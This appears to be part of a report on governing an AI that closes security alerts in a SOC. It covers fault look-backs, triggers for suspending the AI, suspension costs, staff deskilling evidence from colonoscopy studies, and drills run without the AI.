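The figure of 1,200 depends on a guess about the pattern, so the analysts should also check some of the other 38,800 alerts. Even if a random sample of 300 contains no errors, almost 400 of the 38,800 could still have been closed wrongly, but several errors of one kind in the sample would show that the pattern is too narrow. April alerts that match the pattern are also worth checking. If the AI was already closing those without the mailbox log, the fault is older than the update and the look-back has to start earlier.

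The same fault would create much more work in a busy SOC. Tsegai and colleagues write that analysts can face tens of thousands of alerts a day. At 20,000 a day, the fault would affect about 18,600 alerts in a month, which would take about 3,100 hours to check. The organization would have to check the important systems in full, sample the rest and record what it left unchecked as an accepted risk.

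### Triggers fixed in advance

A manager with a long queue has good reasons to put off a suspension, so the organization should decide in advance what will trigger one. The numbers below are examples.

| Trigger | What to suspend | What would justify restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misses a seeded attack on a critical system | Closing that type of alert on critical systems | A fix, then 60 new seeded attacks of that type without a miss |
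| The error rate in audit samples passes a set limit | The kind of case with more errors, or all closures if there is no pattern | A fix, then a new sample with a normal error rate |
| The vendor changes the model | Every decision that the AI makes alone | A pass on the private test set, then a return in stages |
| A data source is lost | Cases that need that source | The source works again, and someone has rechecked cases from the outage |

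If the AI caught all 60 seeded attacks, that would put its miss rate on such attacks below about 5%. Analysts now know the right answers for the 1,200 alerts from the look-back, so the organization can give half to the vendor and keep the rest to test the repair.

The test should also include other kinds of cases. According to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025), a Microsoft model began marking emails from Gmail as spam on April 25, the day after the Adobe fault ended. The two faults may be unrelated, but a test that used only emails with Adobe links would have missed the second one. If nobody can find the cause of an error, the organization can't know which other cases it affects, so the AI should regain its authority only under tight limits, if at all.

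A limit on the sampled error rate has to allow for chance. HSE's guideline distinguishes the normal variation in any process from a change large enough to suggest a specific cause. Suppose 1% of the reported emails that an AI closes are really attacks, and auditors check 300 closed emails a week. They will find three errors a week on average, but in some weeks they will find more by chance.

| Errors in a week's sample that trigger suspension | Needless suspensions a year | Chance of a suspension in the first week if the error rate triples |
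|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | About 10 | 95% |
| 8 or more | Fewer than 1 | 68% |

### Suspicion or proof

Which limit is better depends on what a suspension costs. Let q be the chance that the fault is real, D the damage it would do each day, and S the daily cost of having people do the work. If the analysts would catch the errors, suspending the AI is cheaper on average when

q × D > S, or equivalently q > S / D.

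In the Lisbon example, about 39 matching alerts arrive each day. If the AI's authority over them were suspended, analysts would need 6.5 hours a day to investigate them, which costs about $480 at $75 an hour. If a real fault does $10,000 of damage a day, suspension is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds about 5%. The organization doesn't need to wait for proof, and each day it waits adds about 39 alerts to the look-back.

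Suspending the AI for all alerts would leave analysts with about 1,290 alerts a day to investigate, which would take 215 hours and cost $16,000. That is more than the fault itself costs, even if the fault is certain. The work would also require 36 analysts, and a SOC without them would leave most alerts unread and miss attacks that the AI would have caught.

Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organization may suspend a whole AI system unnecessarily if it can't tell how far an incident extends. To avoid this, the organization needs software that can separate one kind of case from the rest, and it should test it before an emergency. A full suspension still makes sense when the fault has no clear limits, for example if an attacker may have changed the AI's instructions.

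### Whether staff can still do the work

A suspension also assumes that analysts can investigate the cases they get back. The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

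Four Polish colonoscopy centers introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

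The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests workload as a cause, because colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening program, which let the centers take more patients from the waiting list. The patients may therefore have differed too, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. Allan Tucker, another AI professor, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study covered only one AI system and experienced doctors who were interested in taking part.

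The published figures give further reasons for caution:

- After the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI switched on. This is below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance, and it fits the idea that the patients or the workload had changed.
- Five doctors accounted for much of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the other 14 fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. An unusually high rate often falls back toward the average anyway.
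- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

A later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each examination.

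The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian results are compatible with a drop of about five points among experienced doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. An analyst who loses the AI overnight is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

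Nobody appears to have measured loss of skill in security teams. The most quoted figure is a forecast by the research company Gartner, reported in The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*, that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030. Gartner's *AI's Double-Edged Sword* also predicts that half of all enterprises will face irreversible skill shortages in at least two critical roles by then, but neither forecast is evidence that the loss has begun.

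Practitioners have similar fears. An analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared the problem to map reading and expected a generation of staff who can't work without language models. The researchers classed this as anticipated rather than observed. Participants also said constant use is one reason people become less able to check a model's work.

### Drills without the AI

An organization can run drills to test how well its own staff work without the AI. A simple design, suggested by the Polish centers' equipment, is to have software hide the AI's verdicts, summaries and rankings from everyone for one randomly chosen shift a month. This tests more than sending a few cases to analysts without AI, because the whole team loses the AI's help at once and the queue grows.

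| What to measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Share of seeded attacks caught | Whether analysts still recognize an attack |
| False alarms | Whether they escalate everything to be safe |
| Time per case and backlog at the end | How many kinds of case the team could take back |
| Searches that analysts couldn't run | Whether they still have the permissions and know the tools |
| Results early and late in the shift | Whether skill returns with practice |

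An organization that hasn't introduced its AI yet should run the first drill beforehand, because it can't measure a baseline for comparison later. With 40 seeded attacks in each drill, the organization would probably notice if the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%. To notice a fall from 80% to 70% as reliably, it would need about 290 attacks before the AI is introduced and 290 after, so it would have to combine the results of several drills.

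A real attack can happen during a drill, so the AI should keep running with its output hidden from the analysts taking part. If the AI labels an alert on a critical system malicious and an analyst closes it, someone outside the drill should check the alert immediately.

The drill also tests the suspension plan. If analysts turn out to need 20 minutes per sign-in alert instead of 10, taking back the 39 daily alerts in the Lisbon example would require 13 hours of work a day, and the look-back would take 400 hours. In that case, the organization should train or hire people before it lets the AI decide more kinds of cases.
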